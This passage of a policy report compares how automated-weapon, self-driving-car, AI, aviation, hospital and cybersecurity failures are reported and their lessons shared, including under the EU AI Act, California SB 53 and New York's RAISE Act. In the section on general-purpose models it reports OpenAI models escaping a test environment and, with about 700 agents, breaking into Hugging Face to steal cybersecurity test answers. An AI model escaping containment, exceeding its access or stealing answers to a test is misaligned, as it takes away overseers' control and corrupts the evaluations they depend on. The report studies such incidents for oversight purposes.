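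| 2003: crews need much more expertise | Had not made training substantially longer by 2017, and still moved crews on before they became proficient |

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot faced nine enemy missiles while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board said it was puzzled that the known problem of identifying aircraft had never received enough support for a robust fix.

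Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot since the 1970s, wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on automatic mode. The project ended that year, Hawley moved to other work, and the paper stayed unpublished until 2005. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army investigator told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley has an obvious interest in this account, but the Defense Science Board also concluded that operators needed more control.

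The crews' knowledge also faded. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of everything in the air.

Even a quick response to a failure can create a new danger. After the Tornado incident, units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could check a target again before firing, but they left the system in automatic mode. When it reported a missile that didn't exist, an officer ordered the launchers back to ready, intending only to prepare to fire. One fired automatically and destroyed the F/A-18.

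Army procedures help explain why technical lessons lasted better than lessons about people. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), managers had to plan a correction for any equipment defect found in testing. No such rule covered training, and the Army's test evaluators believed they had no authority to demand a plan from the commands responsible for it. Developers could therefore call a problem a training issue and promise to fix it later, but usually nobody fixed it. When the Army tested software meant to correct the failures of 2003, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often.

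### Two Autopilot crashes

The Tesla crashes at Williston and Delray Beach, both in Florida, were almost identical, though they involved different models nearly three years apart.

| | Williston, May 2016 | Delray Beach, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 |
| Truck | Turning left across the car's lanes | Crossing the highway from a side road |
| Car's speed | 74 mph | 69 mph |
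| Driver's hands | Detected on the wheel for 25 seconds of 37 minutes on Autopilot | Apparently not steering in the last 8 seconds |
| Outcome | Trailer sheared off the roof; driver died | The same |

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) attributed the Williston crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on Autopilot. It also said that Autopilot's design had allowed the driver to stop paying attention for long periods. Tesla had not designed the system to recognize a truck crossing its path. The owner's manual limited automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software allowed drivers to use it elsewhere.

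The NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions they weren't designed for, and to find a better way to detect inattention than sensing a hand on the wheel. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that carmakers had set these limits.

The other five companies replied with their plans, but Tesla did not formally respond, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the NTSB accepted the answers from Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW about driver attention, though this doesn't prove that their cars became safer. According to the NTSB (2021), NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans" to develop the checking method. NHTSA had investigated the Williston crash and found no defect, because Tesla's systems had performed as designed and no carmaker it surveyed had designed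 automatic braking for crossing traffic.

Tesla drew a lesson from the Williston crash before the NTSB finished investigating it. In September 2016 it updated Autopilot to warn drivers sooner when they took their hands off the wheel. After three warnings, the car would disable automatic steering for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. The Williston driver had received seven visual warnings on the fatal trip, so the new limit might well have cut off Autopilot before the crash.

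The updated software's warnings could not have helped at Delray Beach. At highway speed, the first warning came after two or three minutes, but the driver seems to have let go of the wheel for only about eight seconds, during which the car traveled about 800 feet. Even a planned European rule requiring a warning after 15 seconds would have been too slow. Tesla could have addressed both crashes by keeping Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic, but it had not done so.

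NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation. It also cited Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use the system and NHTSA's failure to develop the checking method. Four years after the original recommendations, the NTSB's chair wrote to Tesla's chief executive that the company still had not responded (PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*).

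Tesla almost certainly remembered the Williston crash. It held that drivers must stay attentive, so it changed the warnings. The danger remained in a new model because Tesla adopted only the part of the lesson that fit this view.

### Why trained models are different

Fixes to trained AI models are less durable than fixes to ordinary software, which usually stay in place until somebody changes the code. A model's behavior depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. A fix is spread across many of them, so later training for an unrelated purpose can disturb it and bring the failure back. A model trained from scratch doesn't inherit the old weights, so the fix survives only if the developer reuses the training examples or other methods that produced it.

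A new version of a system may remove the cause of an earlier failure without removing the danger. Uber's software in Tempe failed because it erased an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. A single trained network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no separate tracking history to erase, but it could still fail to predict that someone pushing a bicycle will keep crossing the road. Developers should therefore keep the test scenario even when the original explanation no longer applies. For example, the AI Vulnerability Database's test sentence about films can be used on any newer language model.

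Passing such a test once proves little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the old model failed once in 100 attempts. If the new model fails equally often, it has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 attempts in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It would take about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5 percent. If the developer trained the model on the test questions, a pass may show only that it learned those answers.

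Comparing a new model with an old one becomes harder once the company retires the old one. If outsiders can no longer run the old model, they can't confirm that a test reliably triggered the original failure, so they can't tell whether a pass by the new model is evidence of a fix. People comparing car crashes face a similar problem when companies withhold software versions. When a model's weights are public, researchers can keep their own copies and continue testing it after it is retired.

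### When should a lesson expire?

Some lessons should lapse, because every old rule takes time to follow and a long list can hide the rules that still matter. Restarting Patriot every few hours made sense in February 1991, but once a battery had the corrected software, each restart would have left it unable to fire for a minute or more without improving its aim.

Outdated lessons can also cause failures. The calculation that brought down Ariane 5 served no purpose on that rocket after liftoff. Engineers had retained it from Ariane 4, where it ran for about 40 seconds into the flight so that launch staff could quickly resume an interrupted countdown. The Army likewise came out of the 1991 war convinced that automatic mode worked, and was still confident in it when it entered a later war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

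A reasonable way to test whether an old lesson still applies is to switch off the old safeguard in a simulator and try to recreate the original failure in the new system, under the conditions it will face in use. If the harm still occurs, the lesson applies, even if the cause is different. If the harm doesn't occur in enough attempts, or engineers can show that the conditions for it can no longer arise, they can retire the rule.

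The Therac-25 would have failed this test if someone had repeated the Chicago students' editing mistakes on it. A Model 3 on Autopilot would probably have failed a simulation of the Williston crash. The Army could have dropped Patriot's restart rule once a corrected system passed a run of several days. But it would have needed to record that the decision depended on the new software, because a battery running the old version would still have needed the rule.

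## Where do reports required by AI and vehicle laws go?

Several new laws require AI developers to report serious failures to a government office. The office may learn why a system failed, but none of these laws requires it to share the explanation with other developers. New UK and United Nations rules for automated vehicles place more emphasis on learning from failures, though neither set was fully in force in December 2026.

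### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If one causes a serious incident, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must report it to the market surveillance authority, the national office that polices product safety. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* normally gives the provider up to 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone dies and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

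The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission immediately. Nobody has a duty to tell other providers, and a separate article requires officials to protect trade secrets.

The first report may contain little about causes. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's draft form requires providers to describe what went wrong and the likely cause, but leaves definitive root causes to the final report. Providers must also list software and firmware versions, which US vehicle companies can keep from the public. A completed file could contain most of what another developer needs, but only officials would see it. That fits the purpose of the reporting duty, since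 the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as partly an early warning system for market surveillance authorities.

Many autonomous systems fall outside Article 73. The AI Act excludes purely military systems, and only a few of its provisions apply to products such as motor vehicles. Article 73 is not one of them, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A robotaxi crash would instead come under EU vehicle law, which has its own system for reporting to approval authorities. In July 2026 the EU moved machinery into the same group as motor vehicles, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, so most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to factory robots. Under Article 73, makers of AI medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

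Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it probably binds almost nobody yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply to most high-risk systems from December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from August 2028. In July, the Forum reported that some countries had not appointed the authorities they needed and that the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73, which was due in August 2025.

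### General-purpose models in the EU

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had a separate duty since August 2025. They must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the Commission, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should ease one legal fear, though it doesn't stop an injured person from suing.

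The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. Reports should also include a root cause analysis and any related patterns, including data on near misses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

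The first major test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents joined the attack to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the news site Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and to the AI Office.

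Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing is in real-world conditions. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is more doubtful that this one was reportable. The exemption could keep useful lessons out of the reporting system, because another company could repeat OpenAI's mistake while testing its own model, whether or not OpenAI's model was on sale.

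The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month. These powers may produce a fuller account than either company would have volunteered, but the replies go to the AI Office, not to other developers.

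### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A report must include the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A company could apparently meet these requirements without explaining the cause.

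The public can't obtain the reports through records requests. The state may share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but even they may receive versions with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025).

The Hugging Face break-in never entered this system. A state official told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", probably because SB 53 counts most losses of control only if they kill or injure someone. Pho notes that OpenAI and a group of outside investigators made the details public. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

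New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The original bill would have required reports of some hacks that only threatened serious harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. But the final law uses California's definition, so New York probably wouldn't require a report of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face either.

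A developer that learns more after filing a report in New York may amend it but doesn't have to, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This is a serious weakness because companies seldom understand a software failure within three days. The US Standing General Order, by contrast, requires important updates.

California and New York plan to publish annual summaries, but neither had done so by early December 2026. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due in January 2028. If California reviews an incident in mid-January 2027, just after its first summary, other developers may have to wait almost a year to read about it. By then the company may have replaced the model involved.

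The summaries will also combine incidents and leave out company names. So few companies build the most advanced models that a detailed explanation could still reveal which one had failed. To protect the company's identity, officials may have to remove the details that would help its competitors learn from the failure.

California designed SB 53 mainly to give policymakers evidence about AI risks for future policies, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The paper concludes that the state still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Illinois has since enacted incident reporting requirements too (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

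### Automated vehicles in the UK and under UN rules

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to the NTSB's approach. It allows the government to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorized self-driving vehicles. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability, and the Act provides for them to report findings publicly. The government must also monitor how these vehicles perform and publish a report each year.

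A published investigation could give other developers an explanation like the one the NTSB gave after the Tempe crash. But inspectors would probably investigate only a small share of incidents, and the annual reports will cover general performance. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the government planned smaller passenger services from spring 2026 and the full system in the second half of 2027.

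A UN regulation on automated driving systems would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authority that approved them. They would report serious events promptly and the rest in periodic reports. According to the UN guidelines behind the regulation, one purpose of this monitoring is to share lessons from crashes with the whole industry. But the reports go to the authority first, so competitors would depend on it to pass on what it learned.

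A UN working group approved the draft regulation in January 2026 and sent it for a final vote scheduled for June. New UN vehicle regulations take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one could not bind manufacturers before 2027. It also wouldn't bind them in the United States, which isn't a party to the agreement behind these regulations.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies also have a way to warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information of three kinds:

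- vulnerabilities, such as a way to get around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to steal or misuse a model;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

This system sends reports to people who can act on them, since a member's safety engineers could test their own model the same day. But the agreement is voluntary, and outsiders can't see what members exchange. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belong to the Forum, but the public can't tell whether any of them warned the others about break-ins its models carried out during tests.

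In 2025 the Forum's members did not include xAI, France's Mistral or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models many other companies build on. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models attacked, wasn't a member either, so a warning shared only within the Forum might not have reached it.

Competition law limits what members can safely say to each other. US and EU law forbid competitors from coordinating on matters such as price and output, and exchanging sensitive commercial information can be evidence that they did. Describing a faulty test environment carries little legal risk, but promising to delay the next model until everyone has fixed the fault carries more, because competitors would be agreeing on when to release their products.

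In 2014 the two US competition agencies said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and reveals little about prices. That reasoning should cover most reports of vulnerabilities. It applies less clearly to reports of capabilities, because describing what an unreleased model can do also reveals a competitor's progress. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less guidance in doubtful cases.

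### What each system delivers

| System and status in December 2026 | Trigger and deadline | Recipient and confidentiality | What other developers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: formally applies, but most high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Serious incident; 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority, then the Commission; officials protect trade secrets | Nothing required |
| EU general-purpose model duty and code: in force | Serious incident; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office; officials protect trade secrets | Nothing required |
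| California SB 53: in force | Critical safety incident; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services; exempt from records requests | Anonymous annual summary, first due January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act: starts January 2027 | Critical safety incident; 72 hours, plus notice within 24 hours if lives are at risk | New state office, which may share reports with other agencies | Anonymous annual summary from January 2028 |
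| UK Automated Vehicles Act: law, but full system planned for late 2027 | Incident that an inspector investigates; no single deadline in the Act | Inspectors, then the government; findings public | Published findings and annual performance reports |
| UN automated driving regulation: not yet in force | Safety problem in service; prompt or periodic, depending on severity | Approval authority; national rules protect company data | Lessons that authorities choose to share |
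| Frontier Model Forum: operating | Vulnerability, threat or worrying capability; no public deadline | Other members, in confidence | Members receive warnings; outsiders depend on what the Forum publishes |

As written, the laws on mandatory AI reporting therefore inform regulators more than peers. There is hardly any evidence yet about how the reporting systems work in practice, and they could help peers indirectly. A company that already has to tell the AI Office about a failure gives up less secrecy by publishing its own account. Regulators can also compare reports from several companies and notice a pattern that no single developer could see.

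Even regulators will miss some failures, because the reporting deadlines depend on a company noticing the failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 percent of the incidents.

### Can regulators spread a fix without publishing the lesson?

Defenders of confidential reporting can reply that other companies don't need the explanation if a regulator can order a fix. For example, a regulator that learned a test environment had been accidentally connected to the internet could order every developer to check for such a connection before each test. The regulator wouldn't need to name the company that made the mistake, and companies that never read incident reports would still have to act.

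Ordering a remedy without explaining the failure works best when every company needs the same remedy. In the Tempe crash, the software discarded an object's tracking history when its label changed. An order to keep that history would mean little to a developer whose software doesn't use labels. To look for an equivalent fault in their own design, its engineers would need to know how the failure happened. An unexplained safeguard is also easier to drop later, as the Therac-25's designers did with the interlocks used on earlier machines.

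The regulator also needs the power to order the fix. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model's access to the market, but SB 53 doesn't let California's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to change a model. Wiley notes that New York's new office can issue rules requiring companies to publish more, including information after a critical safety incident. The office could use that power to make developers explain how a failure happened while still letting them withhold trade secrets.

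## How do aviation, hospitals and cybersecurity share lessons?

Reports under the new AI laws mostly go to a government office. Aviation has spent decades building ways to get lessons beyond the regulator to every airline, manufacturer and pilot who might need them. Hospitals and computer security specialists have copied parts of that system, with weaker results.

### From an accident to a public report

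Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating accidents. The only purpose it allows is prevention, not blame or liability, as SKYbrary's *Introduction to Accident Investigation* (2023) explains. The airlines' trade association and the international pilots' federation summarize the steps in IATA and IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026):

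1. The country where the accident happened notifies the countries responsible for the aircraft's registration, operator, design and manufacture.
2. An investigation authority, independent of the aviation regulator, takes charge. Each of the other countries may send a representative with technical advisers.
3. If the accident draws wide attention, the authority should publish the established facts within 30 days.
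4. The other countries get 30 days to comment on a draft, or 60 if they ask. If the investigators reject a comment, they should append it to the report.
5. The authority publishes a final report with causes and recommendations, if possible within 12 months.
6. It sends a record to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, using standard categories such as "runway excursion" (leaving the runway).

The second step matters most for transferring lessons because the manufacturer's engineers can learn of a fault during the investigation and correct it in every aircraft of that type. Regulators can then order airlines to install the correction.

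The standard categories let anyone compare accidents across airlines and manufacturers, but reports still differ in which accidents they count. IATA (2026) reports eight fatal accidents in 2025. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports three, because it covers only larger jets and leaves out a Boeing 787 crash whose cause investigators had not yet classified.

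Countries completed only 63 percent of reports on aviation accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the Chicago Convention requires. The rate ranged from 81 percent in Russia and its neighbors to 19 percent in Africa. IATA suggests that accidents have become so rare that many countries have lost the ability to investigate them. Some governments have also halted investigations or handed them to other bodies. ICAO amended Annex 13 in March 2026 to discourage both practices, but the changes don't apply until November 2028.

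### Keeping the report out of court

The U.S. Code bars lawyers from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a suit for damages. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a judge threw out both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. Lawyers can generally use the investigator's factual report, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines separately in *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2010).

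Injured people can therefore prove what happened, and the NTSB can explain why it happened without deciding who pays. Military safety privilege also protects the analysis, but it does so by keeping the analysis from outsiders. The NTSB publishes its analysis, so competitors can read it even though juries can't.

### Confidential reports of near misses

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

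The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program the next year. But it recognized that people would not trust a program run by an agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. It asked NASA to take over, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts with aviation experience screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for details. If they see a hazard, they alert an organization that can fix it. They remove everything that could identify the reporter, add the most useful reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

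The FAA promises not to seek safety reports sent to NASA or use them for enforcement, and says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. Reporting within 10 days can also spare a pilot a fine or a license suspension. This applies only if the violation was accidental and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot has had a clean record for the previous five years. Confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards those reports with the names attached.

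ASRS now receives about 10,000 reports a month, up from 400 in its early days. Its 2.3 million reports have led to more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Many of the resulting fixes are small. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" so pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem. It also doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and because reporting is voluntary, the totals can't show how common a hazard is.

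### Pooled flight data

An aircraft's recorders may capture a near miss that the pilot doesn't notice. Since 2007, airlines have pooled recorder data and staff reports in a program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). ASIAS began with seven airlines and now has more than 220 operators. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, holds the data, and members agree to use it only for safety. Each airline can compare itself with an anonymous average but can't inspect a competitor's record.

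The program can reveal a danger that no single airline would recognize. In 2009, pooled data on cockpit warnings of high ground led the industry to adopt three new safety measures. But sharing data doesn't guarantee a quick remedy. At Denver, reducing the risk of collisions between planes approaching parallel runways took a decade of work, which ended in 2022 with a new approach path.

Confidentiality has a cost too. As of 2021, the FAA did not give its own safety inspectors access to national trends in the data.

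### How much did reporting improve safety?

Flying has become safer. *Airline safety* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The paper suggests several reasons, including better technology, training and the work of the FAA and NTSB, but does not separate their effects.

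In the United States, the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* credits a joint industry and government safety team, along with new aircraft and regulations. The data-pooling program can't have caused much of that fall, because it began only in 2007. ASRS had already been running for 22 years when the fall began, so it probably wasn't the main reason for the sudden improvement either.

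Better aircraft clearly made a large difference. Airbus divides jets into generations, and over the past decade the newest generation had about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the previous one. The newest jets have computers that stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, and Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* credits these computers with helping to cut fatal loss-of-control accidents by 91 percent. Airbus has an interest in this conclusion because it pioneered the technology and sells it, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

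Replacing old planes can by itself account for a large drop in the fatal accident rate. Suppose the older jets have 0.13 fatal accidents per million flights and the newest have 0.04. If the newest jets' share of flights rises from 20 to 60 percent, the overall rate falls by about a third, from 0.112 to 0.076.

However, lessons also spread through new aircraft. NASA traces the origins of the collision warning system partly to ASRS reports. An airline that buys a plane with this system benefits from reports of near misses even if its pilots have never read them.

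Regional figures don't show a simple link between publishing accident reports and flying safely. Russia and its neighbors completed the largest share of reports, yet had 2.26 accidents per million flights between 2021 and 2025. North Asia completed 67 percent and had 0.18. This is weak evidence against reporting, because airlines can learn from reports published anywhere. The fairest conclusion is that reporting helped identify many specific hazards, but nobody has measured how many lives it saved.

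### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual.

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew switched off the motor that was moving the nose and landed safely, but their written report left out important details, including that step. The next morning the same plane crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. As with TWA 514, the crew that crashed didn't know what an earlier crew had done to survive the same problem.

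The international system then worked quickly. Within nine days, Boeing and the FAA had told 737 MAX pilots worldwide how to respond to this kind of fault, though neither named MCAS. Indonesia published its preliminary report within a month. That November, a US captain called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient" in an ASRS report.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated internally that, without a software fix, the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On March 10, 2019, MCAS pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The crew switched off the motor that MCAS controlled, as the instructions advised, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not adjust the nose by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.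 Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days.

Secrecy contributed to the first Boeing 737 MAX crash. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But by the second crash, Boeing, the regulator and the airlines all knew about the danger. They had quickly spread an inadequate remedy, which told pilots what to do. The more important lesson was that one faulty sensor should not be able to make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

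### Warnings before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Databases already contained records of near misses. According to the NTSB analysis presented in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), one system had recorded an average of 66 encounters a month in which a helicopter and an airplane came within 1,000 feet of each other.

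Few people had put the evidence together. The systems had no standard definition of a close encounter, and the first estimates, from the pooled-data program, conflicted with later ones. The Army's safety database had no records of near misses around the airport, partly because few of its crews filed voluntary reports. Controllers feared retaliation for raising safety problems.

According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA failed to act on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators. The agency had the data, the warnings and the power to move the helicopter route, so more reports alone would probably not have prevented the collision.

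### Hospitals

Hospitals collect far more reports than ASRS. By the late 2010s, England's national system was receiving about two million a year, nearly as many as ASRS has received in 50 years. Spending ten minutes reading each one would take about 200 full-time analysts.

Even so, hospital reporting systems miss most of the harm to patients. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospital staff reported only 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients, and found that hospitals made few changes in response to the reported events. Legal protection hasn't solved this, although federal law has since 2005 let hospitals send safety information to specialist organizations without exposing it to lawsuits.

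Macrae, whose study of the Tempe crash appears earlier, argued in 2016 that health services had concentrated on collecting reports and neglected the investigation that makes them useful. A pilot's report can lead one manufacturer to change thousands of planes, while a nurse's report often leads one ward to remind its staff to be careful. Even a more substantial fix might not transfer, because thousands of other hospitals have different procedures.

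Hospitals apply lessons better when they can change the equipment. The cancer drug vincristine is meant to be injected into a vein, and is usually fatal if injected into the spine. According to a British government report in 2000, at least 13 patients had died or been paralyzed since 1985 after mistaken spinal injections. In January 2001, doctors in Nottingham made the same mistake with 18-year-old Wayne Jowett, who died. British safety officials later told hospitals to supply the drug in small drip bags instead of syringes. This makes it very hard to inject into the spine by accident, even if a tired doctor doesn't remember the earlier deaths.

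### Cybersecurity

Experts have proposed an NTSB for computer security since 1991. In 2021, more than 70 specialists at a workshop organized by Harvard's Belfer Center discussed how it might work. In *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, Knake, Shostack and Wheeler (2021) drew on the discussions but did not claim to speak for everyone there.

They especially admired how the NTSB uses companies' expertise without letting companies control the conclusions. Airlines and manufacturers can send technical staff to help establish the facts, but not lawyers or insurance investigators. The NTSB then writes its analysis without the companies. After a cyberattack, by contrast, the victim's lawyers often direct the whole investigation.

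Other parts of aviation's system are harder to copy in cybersecurity. Companies can hide a cyberattack, but a plane crash is obvious. A cyberattack can also involve many more organizations than a crash, which may involve only a few. The SolarWinds attack spread through widely used network software and compromised about nine federal agencies and 100 companies. Attackers can also read published reports and change their methods. Knake and colleagues still recommended publishing findings as widely as possible, with restricted versions where necessary. They also expected an investigating board to need the power to demand evidence.

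The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in 2021, didn't get that power. It sat within the Department of Homeland Security, and its members were officials and industry experts with other jobs. Biden directed it to begin with SolarWinds, but its first review, in 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's most useful review concerned a 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email. Microsoft had published a probable explanation for the theft, then found no evidence to support it. It corrected its statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. In a report published that April, the board concluded that the attack was preventable and Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft accepted responsibility and said it would follow the recommendations.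 The case shows the value of outside investigators, though Microsoft might have cooperated less if the attack had drawn less attention.

In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was partway through reviewing Chinese attacks on US phone companies. Several senators later asked the department to restore the board. Congress created the NTSB by law, but the review board existed only by presidential order, so officials could dismiss its members with a memo.

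### Do the same conditions hold for autonomous systems?

Aviation's advantages reinforce each other. Protected reporters reveal a problem, a trusted analyst explains it, and a regulator can make a few manufacturers fix equipment that many airlines share. Autonomous systems have some of these advantages:

| Condition | Self-driving cars | AI models | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few manufacturers | Yes for robotaxis; less so for driver assistance | Yes for the most advanced models | Yes for major systems |
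| Common equipment | Within a company, rarely between companies | Many products share a model, but developers train their own | Often, across units and allies |
| Protected reporters | No equivalent of ASRS | No equivalent of ASRS | For aircraft accidents, but usually not for strikes |
| Trusted analyst | NTSB, for a few crashes | None with comparable powers | Mostly internal |
| Power to require fixes | Yes, through recalls | Partial in the EU, weak in US states | Yes, within a military |

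Self-driving car companies have a strong regulator but share little equipment. A Boeing correction to the 737 benefits every airline that flies it, but when Waymo corrects its software, Tesla's engineers still have to work out whether their own has a similar fault. NHTSA also both collects crash reports and punishes companies. The FAA abandoned that combination in 1976 because it discouraged people from reporting. A neutral organization could take confidential reports from test drivers and remote operators without needing access to any company's code.

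Just as many airlines fly the same few aircraft models, thousands of businesses build products on a few AI models. A developer that corrects its model can protect all of its business customers at once, but a flaw in the model will reach them just as widely. The AI industry most lacks an independent investigator who can demand evidence. California protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but this protection does not replace a routine way to report near misses.

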